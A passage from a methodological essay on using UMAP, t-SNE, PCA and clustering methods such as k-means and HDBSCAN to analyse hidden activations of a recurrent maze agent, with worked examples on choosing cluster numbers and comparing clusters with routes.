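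Damrich and Hamprecht explain why UMAP pictures look so crisp in the first place. They worked out what the sampling procedure minimises on average, and it isn't the published formula. Unlinked pairs should repel each other with a weight close to 1. Because UMAP pushes only against a few randomly drawn points, the actual weight is

$$\frac{(d_i+d_j)\,m}{2n}$$

where $d_i$ is the sum of the weights on row $i$'s links, usually close to $\log_2 k$, $m$ is the number of random points per link, and $n$ is the number of rows. For the maze recording with default settings, this is about $(3.9+3.9)\times 5/10{,}000$, or 0.004. With so little repulsion, the best similarity on the page for a link of weight $w$ is roughly $w/(w+0.004)$. Links of weight 1, 0.41 and 0.17 all end up with targets of about 0.98 or higher. The careful grading of the weights hardly matters, and what remains is whether two rows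 have a link at all.

They confirmed this on data from worm cells by reversing the weights, so that the farthest of a cell's neighbours had the strongest link. The picture looked much the same, perhaps slightly better. In another test, they gave UMAP 1,000 points spread evenly over a two-dimensional ring and started the layout from the correct positions. UMAP narrowed the band of the ring almost to a line. By the same mechanism, UMAP could shrink a broad bundle of runs through the maze to a thin curve. This would remove most of the variation between runs, which would show whether two routes overlap.

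### What the theorems on t-SNE imply for UMAP

The strongest mathematical results concern t-SNE. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses the silhouette score to measure how well a dataset separates into clusters. For each point, the score compares the average distance to the other points in its cluster with the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. It ranges from −1 to 1, and values near 0 mean that the clusters are barely separated.

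They prove that for any dataset, and any fraction between 0 and 1, there is a second dataset with exactly the same possible t-SNE pictures but a silhouette score only that fraction of the original. A picture with perfect clusters can therefore come from data with almost no separation. The proof uses a property much like the one in the worked example with distances of 101, 102 and 103. Adding the same constant to all squared distances leaves t-SNE's output unchanged. If the constant is large enough, all points become almost equally far apart, but the order of each point's neighbours stays the same. They also prove that for any two pictures t-SNE can produce, there are two datasets with nearly identical distances that produce them.

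None of these theorems covers UMAP, so Bergam and colleagues tested it separately. They built an impostor dataset from measurements of 2,638 blood cells, with much weaker separation between clusters. UMAP produced similar clusters for the original and the impostor but arranged them differently. The arrangement probably changed because the impostor adds a constant to squared distances, whereas UMAP's weights don't change only when a constant is added to plain distances. When they made tiny changes to 200 points that were almost equally far apart, the UMAP plots varied as widely as the t-SNE ones.

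It is less clear how much of this applies to a recording with 64 columns. The most extreme impostors need nearly as many dimensions as points. In 64 dimensions, at most 65 points can all be equally far from each other, so 5,000 rows cannot come arbitrarily close to that arrangement. The theorems show that the picture alone is not enough to judge how strong a separation is, but they don't estimate how much the picture exaggerates the clusters in a typical recording.

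A third result is that t-SNE can hide outliers. However far a point lies from the rest of a large dataset, the picture can show a gap of at most about 3.3 times the width of everything else. In practice the gap was usually far smaller, and outliers often landed inside ordinary clusters. UMAP's guaranteed full-strength link between each point and its nearest neighbour also pulls outliers toward other points. If an agent gets stuck in a corner once and its activity becomes unlike anything else in the recording, the picture might place those rows in the middle of a normal cluster.

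### The dispute over two-dimensional pictures

Some researchers conclude that such plots are unsuitable even for exploration. Bergam and colleagues describe the best-known critique, published by Chari and Pachter in 2023, which argued that t-SNE and UMAP heavily distort distances and often misrepresent neighbourhoods and clusters. Chari and Pachter used data from single-cell genomics, where each row is a cell and each column is the activity of a gene, so the tables resemble recordings from a network.

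However, as Bergam and colleagues acknowledge, there is a good reason to ignore a constant in the distances, which is that doing so can remove noise. Suppose each of the 64 units fluctuates independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. This adds about $64\times 2\times 0.1^2=1.28$ to the squared distance between any two rows. If the average states for the two routes are 1 apart, rows from the same route are typically about 1.13 apart and rows from different routes about 1.51. The silhouette score is then only about 0.25, even though the two groups are real and most rows have their nearest neighbours in their own group. A picture with two distinct clusters shows the correct grouping, although it exaggerates the distance between the groups.

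In umap-learn's clustering guide, a density-based method assigned only 17% of the handwritten digits in a 50-dimensional version of MNIST to any cluster. After UMAP, it assigned 99%, and the clusters agreed closely with the true digits, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These results are weaker support for using UMAP on the maze activity than they seem, because we already know there are ten digits but don't know whether the maze activity falls into separate groups.

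Much of the harm comes from how people read the plots. Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, examined citations in 21,249 publications and closely read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. They found that misinterpretation was common, especially when researchers drew conclusions by eye. One frequent mistake is to treat the distance between two clusters in a plot as a measure of how different they are. The review deliberately excluded computer science, so it doesn't show how often neural network researchers make the same mistake.

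The analyst can settle a particular case by examining the graph before UMAP lays it out. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) proposes two measures for this. Precision is the share of a row's link weight that goes to rows with the same label. Recall is the share of all rows with that label that the row links to. For the maze, the analyst could label the rows by route, remove links within the same episode because they would raise the score automatically, and then compute precision on the stretch that both routes share.

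If the two routes are equally common and the graph contains no information about them, precision should be near 0.5. If the picture still shows two clean clusters, the layout created them. A precision near 1 means that the routes were already separated among the neighbours in activation space. If the picture then shows a single mixed cloud, the layout has hidden a real difference.

### PCA, t-SNE and PaCMAP

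Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest alternative and the best first look for a layer of 64 units. It finds the direction in activation space along which the rows vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Plotting the rows along the first two directions gives a two-dimensional picture. Projecting points onto a plane can bring them closer together but never push them apart, so two groups are at least as far apart in the data given to PCA as they are in the plot. PCA also cannot split a continuous cloud, as Liu and colleagues note in their continuity study. Each PCA axis comes with a list of how much every unit contributes to it, whereas the axes of a UMAP picture have no meaning of their own.

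In PCA, large variation can hide small variation. In a navigating agent, the first two components may well follow position, while the difference between routes appears in the fifth. The analyst should therefore check later components before concluding that the routes are the same. PCA also handles curved structure poorly. According to umap-learn's guide, 50 components retain most of the variation in MNIST, but results quickly get much worse with far fewer.

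PCA is preferable when rare states matter. In a comparison by Bergam and colleagues, 50 of 5,050 bank customers were fraudsters. PCA kept most of them apart from the other customers, while t-SNE mixed them in. An analyst looking for the few episodes in which an agent hesitates or gets lost faces a similar task.

Speed is irrelevant to the choice between UMAP and t-SNE at this size, though it is often the reason for choosing UMAP. On a table of 1,797 rows and 64 columns, McInnes and colleagues measured 9 seconds for UMAP and 17 for t-SNE. t-SNE is the better choice if the analyst wants to compare a map with older t-SNE maps of game-playing agents, or test it with the tools that Liu and colleagues demonstrated on t-SNE. Their score for spurious fragments took 16 seconds to compute for 5,000 points on a laptop.

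PaCMAP is a newer method that, like UMAP, works by attraction and repulsion. Islam and Fleischer found that its attraction between neighbours is always too weak to make them jump past each other. On MNIST, it gave good results at every constant step size they tried, whereas UMAP needed a small one for its attraction. PaCMAP is therefore a sensible check when a UMAP plot changes with the seed or the starting positions. But because PaCMAP belongs to the same family as UMAP, and the continuity study lists it among the methods its framework applies to, agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between UMAP and PCA.

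UMAP may give the clearest view of a curved or looping path through activation space, which would overlap itself in a PCA projection. A separation between routes that appears only in UMAP is a reason to check the 64-dimensional distances. If the separation also appears in some pair of principal components, the analyst at least knows that it is not an artifact of UMAP.

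## Grouping the points with k-means and choosing the number of groups

K-means tries to find the $k$ groups that minimise the sum

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\;\sum_{x\in C_j}\lVert x-\mu_j\rVert^2$$

where $C_j$ is the set of points in group $j$ and $\mu_j$ is their average, the group's center. The algorithm starts from $k$ provisional centers and alternates between two steps. In the assignment step, each point joins the group with the nearest center. In the update step, each center moves to the average of its points. Neither step can increase the sum, so the centers eventually stop moving.

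K-means can stop at a poor grouping. For example, with $k=2$ and four points at the corners of a rectangle 4 wide and 1 high, the best grouping pairs the two left corners and the two right corners. The squared distances from the points to their centers then sum to 1. But if the centers start at the two left corners, each center's group also includes the right corner at the same height. The centers then move to the middle of the top and bottom edges and stay there, with a sum of 16.

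A starting rule called k-means++ makes this less likely. It picks the first center at random from the points, then picks each further center with probability proportional to a point's squared distance from the nearest center already chosen. In the rectangle, the squared distances from the first corner to the others are 1, 16 and 17, so the chance of the bad start falls from 1 in 3 to 1 in 34. Repeating the procedure and keeping the run with the lowest sum reduces the risk further. *The characteristic patterns of neuronal avalanches in mice under anesthesia*, which clusters the hidden activations of small networks, uses k-means++ with ten sets of starting centers. The maze recording is small enough to use a hundred sets.

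### What k-means does to a continuous path

K-means returns $k$ groups even when the data contain none, and good starting centers don't prevent this. For example, points spread evenly along a line of length $L$ have a variance of $L^2/12$. Cutting the line into $k$ equal pieces reduces the variance within each piece to $L^2/(12k^2)$. With $k=4$, this is a 94% reduction, even though the data have no gaps.

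Real groups can look much worse by this measure. In the earlier example, the two routes' means are 1 apart, and the fluctuations have a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of the 64 units. The fluctuations contribute $64\times0.01=0.64$ to the variance and the difference between routes contributes $0.5^2=0.25$, so dividing the rows perfectly by route removes only 28% of the variance.

The activity of an agent that moves smoothly may well look more like the line than the two groups. Flato, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing principles of autonomous thermal soaring in windy conditions*, trained a simulated glider to circle in a column of rising air while the wind carried the column sideways. They clustered the activations in the network's hidden layers and found four clusters. One appeared briefly at the start of each flight, while the glider was looking for the rising air. In the fully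 trained agent, the other three divided the circle by the glider's angle to the wind, covering −100° to 90°, 90° to 180°, and the remaining 80°.

The network received this angle as an input, so Flato and colleagues repeated the analysis on an agent without it and found a similar division. This is good evidence that the activity follows the phase of the circle, but weaker evidence for three separate modes. The glider passes through every angle in turn, and k-means with $k=3$ would also cut a smooth loop into three arcs. Measuring the distance between consecutive activity vectors would help to tell separate modes from a smooth loop, since the distance should peak at the cluster boundaries only if the network switches modes there.

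We also can't conclude that there is a gap in the network's activity just because the agent chooses between two distinct routes. Hidden Markov models jump at random between a few discrete states, but *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) shows that recurrent networks can reproduce the statistics of these models' output even though their own state space is continuous.

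### Clustering the picture or the whole layer

Liu and Borisyuk ran k-means on the two-dimensional UMAP embedding, with $k=4$ in the example they show. The groups therefore depend on distances in the embedding, and UMAP does not preserve the distances between the original states. Where UMAP has split a gradual change into two separate pieces, k-means will tend to place a boundary in the gap, and colouring the points by group will make the split look more convincing.

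Clustering the 64-dimensional vectors avoids these distortions, but k-means still works best when the groups are round and of similar size, because it puts the boundary between two groups halfway between their centers. States recorded along a route are more likely to form long strips. Suppose the activity drifts by 4 units along the shared approach, and the two routes stay 1 unit apart throughout. With $k=2$, dividing the states by route reduces the variance within groups by 0.25, whereas dividing them into an early half and a late half reduces it by 1. K-means will therefore separate early states from late ones, and both groups will contain both routes, even though there is a clear gap between the routes. For two equal strips, k-means will divide the states by route only if the gap is more than half the length of a strip.

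A larger $k$ can separate routes that a smaller one merges. With $k=6$, cutting each strip into three leaves a variance of 0.15, while cutting the whole approach into six mixed pieces leaves 0.29. So if clustering the full layer at a low $k$ fails to separate the routes, that doesn't show that the layer represents them the same way.

It makes sense to cluster both the embedding and the full vectors, with the same $k$, and count how the two sets of labels overlap. If route clusters appear in both, the UMAP layout did not create them. If they appear only in the embedding, UMAP may have split a group that is connected in the full space, or it may have separated two real strips that k-means could not separate in 64 dimensions. The share of each row's graph links that go to rows from the same route can distinguish these cases, because it uses neither the layout nor k-means. If the route clusters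 appear only in the full vectors, the layout has probably hidden them.

A compromise is to embed the rows in more than two dimensions, as umap-learn's guide recommends. According to the guide, ten dimensions take little more computation than two. The extra dimensions can preserve more of the original arrangement, but the analyst can no longer see the embedding directly.

### HDBSCAN and the digit benchmark

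UMAP's FAQ calls k-means "a poor choice" for clustering an embedding, because UMAP does not necessarily produce round clusters. It recommends HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions separated by sparser ones. For each point, HDBSCAN measures the distance to, say, the tenth-nearest neighbour, which is large where points are sparse. It then joins points into groups as the distance allowed between them grows, treating points in sparse areas as farther apart than they are. The final clusters are the groups that persist over a wide range of distances. They can have any shape, and HDBSCAN can leave a point unassigned as noise.

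HDBSCAN is also the density-based method from the clustering guide's digit example. The full comparison includes k-means and measures agreement with the true digits by the adjusted Rand index, the scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Data | Algorithm | Images labelled | Adjusted Rand index, labelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 pixel values | k-means, $k=10$ | 100% | 0.37 |
| 50 principal components | HDBSCAN | 17% | 0.998 |
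| 2 UMAP dimensions | HDBSCAN | 99% | 0.93 |

Over all images, with the unlabelled ones counted as a separate cluster, HDBSCAN scores 0.92 with UMAP and 0.05 without it. In 50 dimensions the points are so spread out that HDBSCAN finds few dense regions, and UMAP brings the points closer together.

The comparison does not include k-means on the UMAP embedding. The improvement from 0.37 to 0.92 comes from changing both the space and the algorithm, so we can't use the benchmark to estimate how much HDBSCAN would improve on Liu and Borisyuk's procedure. K-means was also given the correct number of classes, which no one can supply for a maze recording.

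HDBSCAN doesn't need $k$, but it needs a minimum cluster size, which the guide sets to 500 for its 70,000 digits. The same proportion of a 5,000-row recording would be about 36 rows, fewer than in a typical episode. If UMAP places each episode in a separate strand, HDBSCAN could return a cluster for every episode. Setting the minimum above the length of the longest episode prevents this, but it could exclude a real cluster, such as the 100 or so rows that the shortcut runs may have on one part of the approach. It is safer to allow small clusters and count how many episodes contribute rows to each.

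On an evenly filled path, the correct result would be a single cluster, which the standard Python package for HDBSCAN excludes by default unless the analyst enables it. HDBSCAN will also treat a tear in the embedding as a real boundary because the tear is sparse. For the route question, its main advantage over k-means is that it doesn't split a dense region just to reach a required number of groups.

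### Rules for choosing k

If the analyst does use k-means, the most common way to choose $k$ is the elbow rule. The analyst plots the remaining within-group variance against $k$ and looks for a bend, after which further groups bring little improvement. Another common choice is the $k$ with the highest silhouette score, the comparison of distances within and between clusters from the previous section. Both rules can be worked out exactly for points spread evenly along a line:

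| $k$ | Variance left within groups | Mean silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.59 |
| 4 | 6% | 0.57 |
| 5 | 4% | 0.56 |
| 6 | 3% | 0.55 |

The variance drops steeply and then flattens, so an analyst could easily see an elbow at 3 or 4. The silhouette score is highest at $k=2$, where its value of 0.63 would look like good separation. By comparison, the two real groups with 64 noisy units scored only about 0.25.

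The silhouette score is undefined for $k=1$ because its formula needs a nearest other cluster, so it cannot show that the data has no groups. *Encoding of visual stimuli and behavioral goals in distinct anatomical areas* reduced the responses of monkey neurons with UMAP, applied k-means, and used the silhouette score to choose a number of clusters from one to ten, although the score could not have selected one.

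*Unsupervised, piecewise linear decoding enables an accurate prediction of muscle activity* reports silhouette scores for neural recordings clustered without UMAP. In a space of 12 principal components, the scores stayed near 0.2 with no clear peak, so they were little help in choosing the number of clusters. The paper takes 0 as the score of uniformly distributed points. That is roughly right in 12 dimensions but far off for points spread along a path, which is close to one-dimensional no matter how many dimensions the surrounding space has.

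Choosing $k$ by the silhouette score can also hide a real difference between routes. Liu and Borisyuk found that the clearest separation in their embeddings was between the corridor and the space below it. If, for example, the average distance between two rows is 1 when they share a region and route, 2 when they share only a region, and 10 when they come from different regions, then four clusters, one for each combination of region and route, score $(2-1)/2=0.5$. Two clusters, one per region, score $(10-1.5)/10=0.85$. An analyst who picks the highest score will therefore choose $k=2$, which groups the two routes together within each region.

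The gap statistic can select $k=1$. It compares the logarithm of the k-means sum with its average on artificial datasets without groups, usually points scattered evenly over a box around the real ones. The chosen $k$ is the smallest one after which the difference stops growing, allowing for chance. But a curved path fills very little of the box. Cutting a thin curve into $k$ pieces shrinks its sum roughly in proportion to $1/k^2$, while the sum for a filled square shrinks only as $1/k$. The difference therefore keeps growing with $k$, and the rule tends to favour more and more groups. Smooth random paths with the same number of episodes and similar steps would probably make a fairer comparison than a filled box.

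Stability is the remaining common criterion. The analyst draws half of the episodes at random, clusters them, repeats this many times, and checks whether rows that appear in two draws stay grouped in the same way. The draws have to consist of whole episodes, because if the analyst removed single rows, near-copies from the steps before and after would remain and the clusters would hardly change. The analyst also has to rerun UMAP on every draw, or the test won't include variation in the layout. When Liu and Borisyuk repeated k-means on their heatmaps of single units, the groups varied slightly but showed similar features. This suggests that the starting centers had little effect, but repeated runs on the same data can't show how the groups would change with other episodes.

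Unstable clusters are a good reason to reject a value of $k$, but stable clusters can still be arbitrary. For example, k-means with $k=4$ always divides an evenly filled line near 25%, 50% and 75% of its length, even though the line has no separate groups. An evenly filled loop has no separate groups either, but the boundaries can fall anywhere on it, so its clusters look unstable.

Some researchers compare several values of $k$. The study of neuronal avalanches used $k=4$ because fewer clusters showed only part of the pattern and more clusters repeated it. This is a sensible way to explore the data, but if researchers choose $k$ after seeing the result, they cannot also use the clustering to confirm it.

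For recurrent networks that process strings of symbols, *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) recommends deliberately starting with far too many clusters. Each cluster becomes a state in a diagram, with arrows showing which symbol leads to which state. A standard procedure then merges states that would produce the same outputs for every possible sequence of future inputs. No such exact procedure exists for the maze, because 12 of its 36 inputs are distances that vary continuously. An analyst could still merge clusters that lead to similar actions, but merging them by the route the agent later takes would assume the result the clusters are meant to reveal.

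Whichever rule is used, the analyst still has to check for a gap between clusters. For two neighbouring clusters, the analyst can project their 64-dimensional vectors onto the line through both centers and plot how many fall at each point. If there are as many vectors around the midpoint as on either side, k-means has cut through a continuous range. If there is a dip, it helps to follow individual episodes. Episodes that cross the dip in a step or two suggest a fast switch between states, while a dip that no episode crosses suggests that the states occur in separate episodes.

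### Clustering that uses the order of the steps

Everything so far treats the rows as an unordered set. Baram, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models*, changed the assignment step of k-means to take account of time, an idea that Ben Zrihem and colleagues also used. The row at step $t$ joins the group $j$ that minimises

$$\sum_{s=t-w}^{t+w}\lVert x_s-\mu_j\rVert^2$$

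so its neighbours up to $w$ steps away count as well. If one row strays towards another center while the rows around it stay put, it keeps their label. The cost is that short events disappear. When the centers are equally distinct, an event of $w$ steps or fewer is a minority in every window that contains it. With $w=7$, this could remove most of a right-angle turn in the shortcut maze, which takes about eight steps.

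Baram and colleagues tried 15 to 25 clusters and windows of 1 to 7 steps on agents that played Atari games. They chose that range of clusters because fewer seemed too simple and more were too cumbersome for a person to analyse. They ranked the settings by four measures: how compact the clusters were, how predictable the next cluster was, how rarely the agent moved between clusters, and how well a simplified model made of the clusters reproduced the network's own value estimates. The measures conflicted, since small windows gave compact clusters but more movement between them, so they chose the setting that ranked near the top on all four.

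Several details of this method would cause problems in a study of routes. The window includes later steps, so a row recorded just before the routes diverge can get its label from activity after they diverge, making the clusters appear to predict the route. A window of only earlier steps would avoid this. Baram and colleagues also clustered three coordinates, two from t-SNE and the network's value estimate. In the maze, the value estimate could separate the routes simply because the shortcut brings the reward closer. An optional version of their method adds a penalty for clusters with unpredictable successors. A cluster on the shared approach would incur this penalty because the agent may continue by either route, so k-means would tend to split the cluster by route even if the activity barely differed.

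Another approach clusters pieces of the path instead of single steps. TRACLUS, an algorithm originally used for hurricane tracks and animal movements, cuts each trajectory where its direction changes sharply and replaces the parts with straight segments. It then uses a density rule to group segments that lie close together, run parallel and point the same way, leaving out isolated segments as noise. In activation space, it could separate two stretches that pass through the same region in different directions, which k-means on single steps cannot do.

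In *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, Remman and Lekkas (2024) applied TRACLUS to an agent that drives an underpowered car out of a valley. They recorded the activations of the network's second-to-last layer, which has 64 units, over 100 episodes. In the full 64-dimensional space, TRACLUS returned 17 clusters, several of which mixed different behaviours, such as accelerating left and accelerating right. After they reduced the data to 13 dimensions with PaCMAP, TRACLUS returned 42 clusters, which they found more meaningful.

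The increase is hard to interpret. Remman and Lekkas chose 13 dimensions because the first 13 principal components held about 99.9% of the variance, so removing the rest would hardly have changed the distances. Most of the extra clusters therefore probably come from how PaCMAP rearranged the points and from the new density threshold that TRACLUS then needed. Some may be real behaviours and others fragments. Remman and Lekkas had also chosen the main PaCMAP setting by looking for the picture that separated the data most clearly, which favours fragments. They then assigned every noise segment to its nearest cluster, so the map covered all of the car's behaviour but no longer showed which segments fitted no cluster.

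Researchers studying brain recordings often fit a model that includes the switching between states. *Inference of Neural Dynamics Using Switching Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Zhang and Saxena, describes hidden Markov models and switching linear dynamical systems as common tools for finding discrete states, and develops a nonlinear alternative because brain activity may not follow linear rules. A hidden Markov model gives each state a typical pattern of activity and a probability of moving to each of the other states. If switches are improbable, a brief fluctuation doesn't cause one, so the analyst needs no fixed window.

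The analyst still has to choose the number of states, and such a model can divide a smooth path into stages, just as k-means does. The usual fitting procedure also labels each step using the whole episode, including what happens after the routes diverge. To study plans, the analyst should label each step using only earlier steps.

### Building the clusters into training

Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering*, make clustering part of the network instead of a separate analysis. They add a module that reduces the network's features to a few dimensions and assigns them to clusters while the agent is learning. The module replaces t-SNE, whose maps change from run to run, and removes much of the work of labelling a map by hand.

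The policy in this design receives the cluster assignment along with the other features, so training can shape the clusters and the behaviour together. This makes the clusters easier to interpret, but clear groups may exist because the module encouraged them, so they cannot show whether an ordinary recurrent layer, like the one in the shortcut maze, would have formed them too. The design is more useful for building an agent with interpretable states than for finding out what an existing agent has learned.

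## Comparing the clusters with the agent's positions and routes

K-means assigns each time step to one cluster, and the log records the agent's position at that step. The analyst can draw a floor plan of the maze for each cluster and mark the agent's position at every time step in that cluster with a dot. With $k=4$, this produces four plans. Liu and Borisyuk drew such plans and used a larger marker for the starting position of each run, so a reader can see which clusters contain the starts of runs.

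If the clusters follow location, the dots on each plan fill a different part of the maze. If they follow the route, the dots on two plans fill the same part of the maze but belong to runs that later took different routes. A dot alone doesn't show where the run went next, so it helps to colour the dots by the route taken, or to draw the rest of each run as a faint line. With thousands of time steps, the dots overlap, and a patch of 500 can look as solid as a patch of 50. Shading grid squares by the number of time steps in each avoids this. The number of episodes contributing to each cluster can go next to its plan.

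### Corridor and route in the maze agent

Liu and Borisyuk show an agent trained with $p=0.1$ and recorded late in training. They clustered all the time steps from its 100 evaluation episodes with $k=4$. The UMAP plot divided most clearly between steps in the corridor and steps below it, and clusters rarely contained both. In this agent, and often in other well-trained agents, steps from long-path and shortcut runs also fell into different clusters.

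The corridor division is less surprising than the route division. The corridor is narrow, so several of the agent's sight lines usually meet a wall after a short distance, and the inputs alone would probably separate the two regions. The route division is more interesting, at least below the corridor, where runs on both routes pass through many of the same places. Inside the corridor, location and route are harder to tell apart. Runs through the shortcut enter at the middle, so any cluster confined to the stretch before that point contains only long-path steps, whatever the network represents.

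Liu and Borisyuk used this pattern to sort the time steps into four trajectory sets, called pre-entrance, pre-shortcut, post-entrance and post-shortcut. The sorting was based on whether the agent was below the corridor or in it, and which way it entered the corridor in that episode. The sets depend only on the route the agent took, so a long-path run counts as long-path even if the shortcut was open. When Liu and Borisyuk coloured a UMAP picture by these sets, some areas contained only pre-entrance points, and in another, pre-entrance and pre-shortcut points overlapped. They then measured the distance between the sets in the full activation space.

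The paper does not make clear how closely the four clusters agree with the four sets. Its text describes the clustered picture and the coloured picture as showing the same points, but according to the captions, the first comes from an agent with $p=0.1$ and the second from an agent with $p=0.8$. If the captions are right, readers cannot compare the two groupings for any single agent, even by eye.

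### Counting instead of looking

A table that counts the time steps for each combination of cluster and route makes the comparison exact. It should cover only the steps below the corridor, because the easy division between corridor and non-corridor steps would otherwise raise the adjusted Rand index. Suppose the four trajectory sets are equally large, and k-means returns two clusters in the corridor and two below it, where each cluster contains both routes equally. These clusters contain no information about the route, yet their adjusted Rand index against the four sets is 0.33, well above the chance level of 0.

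The following numbers are invented. They describe 2,000 time steps below the corridor, which k-means has divided into two clusters:

| | Long path | Shortcut | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cluster B | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |

The simplest summary is purity, the share of time steps that belong to the commonest route in their cluster:

$$\text{purity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_j \max_r n_{jr}$$

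Here $n_{jr}$ is the number of steps in cluster $j$ on route $r$, and $N$ is the total number of steps. The most common route is the long path in cluster A and the shortcut in cluster B, so purity is $(900+700)/2{,}000=0.80$. Always guessing the long path, without using the clusters, would be right for 1,200 of the 2,000 steps, or 0.60. Purity can never fall below this share, so a purity value means little unless the share is also given.

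The adjusted Rand index works with pairs of time steps. The clusters and the routes agree about a pair if both put the two steps together, or if both keep them apart. The plain Rand index $R$ is the share of pairs on which they agree, and the adjusted version corrects it for chance:

$$\text{ARI}=\frac{R-E}{1-E}$$

where $E$ is the average agreement if the steps are shuffled at random among clusters of the same sizes. In the example, $R$ is 0.68 and $E$ is 0.50, so the adjusted index is $0.18/0.50=0.36$.

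Part of the gap between 0.80 and 0.36 comes from the different zero points. If we rescale purity so that always guessing the long path scores 0, it falls from 0.80 to $(0.80-0.60)/(1-0.60)=0.50$. The rest comes from counting pairs of steps. If we match cluster A to the long path and cluster B to the shortcut, 80% of the steps are in the right cluster. The two groupings agree about a pair when both steps are in the right cluster or both are in the wrong one, which happens with probability $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$. A misplaced step makes the groupings disagree about every pair it forms with a correctly placed step, so errors lower the pair score more than they lower purity.

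The two measures also respond differently to extra clusters. If k-means splits cluster A into two halves with 450 long-path and 50 shortcut steps each, purity stays at 0.80, but the adjusted Rand index drops to 0.21 because many pairs of long-path steps are now in different clusters. If every step is its own cluster, purity is 1 and the adjusted index is 0, so purity is a poor way to compare different values of $k$. The lower adjusted index can also be misleading, because an agent's activity may well pass through several states on one route. Splitting the long path into early and late parts doesn't make the clusters any worse at distinguishing the routes.

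Purity can also miss a difference between clusters when one route is much more common. This is likely for agents trained with $p=0.1$, which on average took the long path in about three quarters of their evaluation runs. Suppose that 1,500 of the 2,000 steps are long-path steps, and that cluster A has 900 of them and 50 shortcut steps, while cluster B has 600 and 450. The long path is the most common route in both clusters, so purity is 0.75, the same as the accuracy of always guessing the long path, even though shortcut steps make up 5% of cluster A and 43% of cluster B. The adjusted Rand index of 0.12 reflects this difference but gives little sense of its size. It is best to print the table itself and use the summary numbers to compare agents.

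Neither number accounts for the dependence between time steps from the same episode. The chance level in the adjusted index is calculated as if single steps were shuffled, so chance can produce larger values than the formula predicts. A better comparison is to shuffle the routes among whole episodes, recompute the index, and repeat this about a thousand times. If the shuffled data often give an index of 0.36 or higher, the match is weak evidence, however many time steps there are.

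### Clusters found without labels

Liu and Borisyuk used two kinds of evidence that are easy to confuse. In their cluster analysis, k-means grouped the points without any information about routes, so the groups could have matched something else or nothing recognisable. In the picture with the trajectory sets, they coloured the points by an existing label and checked whether the colours separated.

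A cluster analysis tests whether the route is among the largest differences in the activity. Colouring the points by route tests only whether the activity differs between routes at all, so it can reveal a small difference that k-means would miss. But the analyst chooses the label, and any label that correlates with the real cause of a difference will also separate the points. An analyst who tries enough labels and viewing angles will probably find a plot where the colours separate well.

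In their soaring study, Flato and colleagues found clusters without using labels. Their network is not recurrent. It has two hidden layers of 200 units, and its only memory is a list of measurements from the previous eight seconds, included in its input. The researchers joined the activations of all hidden units into one vector per time step and ran k-means on these vectors without first applying UMAP or t-SNE. They chose the number of clusters with an automatic version of the elbow rule. They compared the clusters with what the glider was doing only afterwards.

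Most of the clusters followed the glider's angle to the wind. This angle is continuous, so instead of a two-column table, the glider study plotted how often each cluster occurred at each angle, for three copies of the network saved early, midway and late in training. The clusters matched the angle more and more closely during training. This comparison is worth copying in the maze, because a match that was just as good early in training would be hard to attribute to a learned skill. However, it doesn't fully isolate what the network learned, because the three copies also flew differently. Their inputs therefore differed, which may explain some of the change in the clusters.

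*Deep Reinforcement Learning on a Budget* (Beeching, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) describes a recurrent agent in a task closer to the shortcut maze. The maze is built on the video game Doom and is full of red and green objects. A large object at the centre is either red or green, and the agent has to collect the small objects of the same colour. It gains 25 health points for each correct object and loses 25 for each wrong one. It also loses one point per time step, which discourages wandering. Its memory is a gated recurrent unit with 128 units, twice as many as in the shortcut maze.

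In one episode, many of the recurrent units changed abruptly at step 21, when the agent first saw the central object. Beeching and colleagues then ran the trained agent 100 times, picked 2,000 hidden states at random from these runs, and mapped them with t-SNE. They identified three groups in the map. According to their further analysis, one group contains states from the initial exploration, one from the search for red objects, and one from the search for green objects. Picking states at random leaves an average of 20 per run, which makes it less likely that each run forms its own strand.

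This study falls between clustering and colouring. The paper reports no clustering algorithm, so the three groups are the researchers' reading of the map. They coloured the points by time step, not by the colour of the central object, and joined the points of 20 runs with grey lines to show how a run moves between groups. The colouring supports the claim that the exploration group comes early, but a table of group against object colour would have tested the claims about the other two groups more directly.

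Even if the red and green groups are as clean as described, a remembered colour is a different kind of state from a chosen route. The central object's colour determines what the agent should collect, so the agent has to remember it to do well. The closest equivalent in the shortcut maze is remembering whether the pink wall was there. A network could form separate clusters for open and closed episodes, and if the agent took every open shortcut, these clusters would also match its routes.

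### Points coloured by a known label

Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners*, used colouring on networks performing a restless four-armed bandit task, in which the agent picks one of four options at every step and the options' rewards drift over time. The networks were LSTMs with noise added to their computations, and each received its previous choice and the resulting reward as input. The researchers reduced the hidden activity to three principal components, which held 73% of the variance on average, and coloured each point by the option chosen. The four colours formed separate clusters in a similar pattern across all the networks they examined, though its orientation varied. The clusters overlapped most where the network expected little reward, and there it also tended to switch to another option.

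The overlap is the most informative part of the picture. The previous choice is one of the network's inputs, so when the network repeats its choice, the point's colour matches an input, and we should expect the colours to separate. Only the points where the network switches its choice can show whether the activity contains a choice that the network has not just been given.

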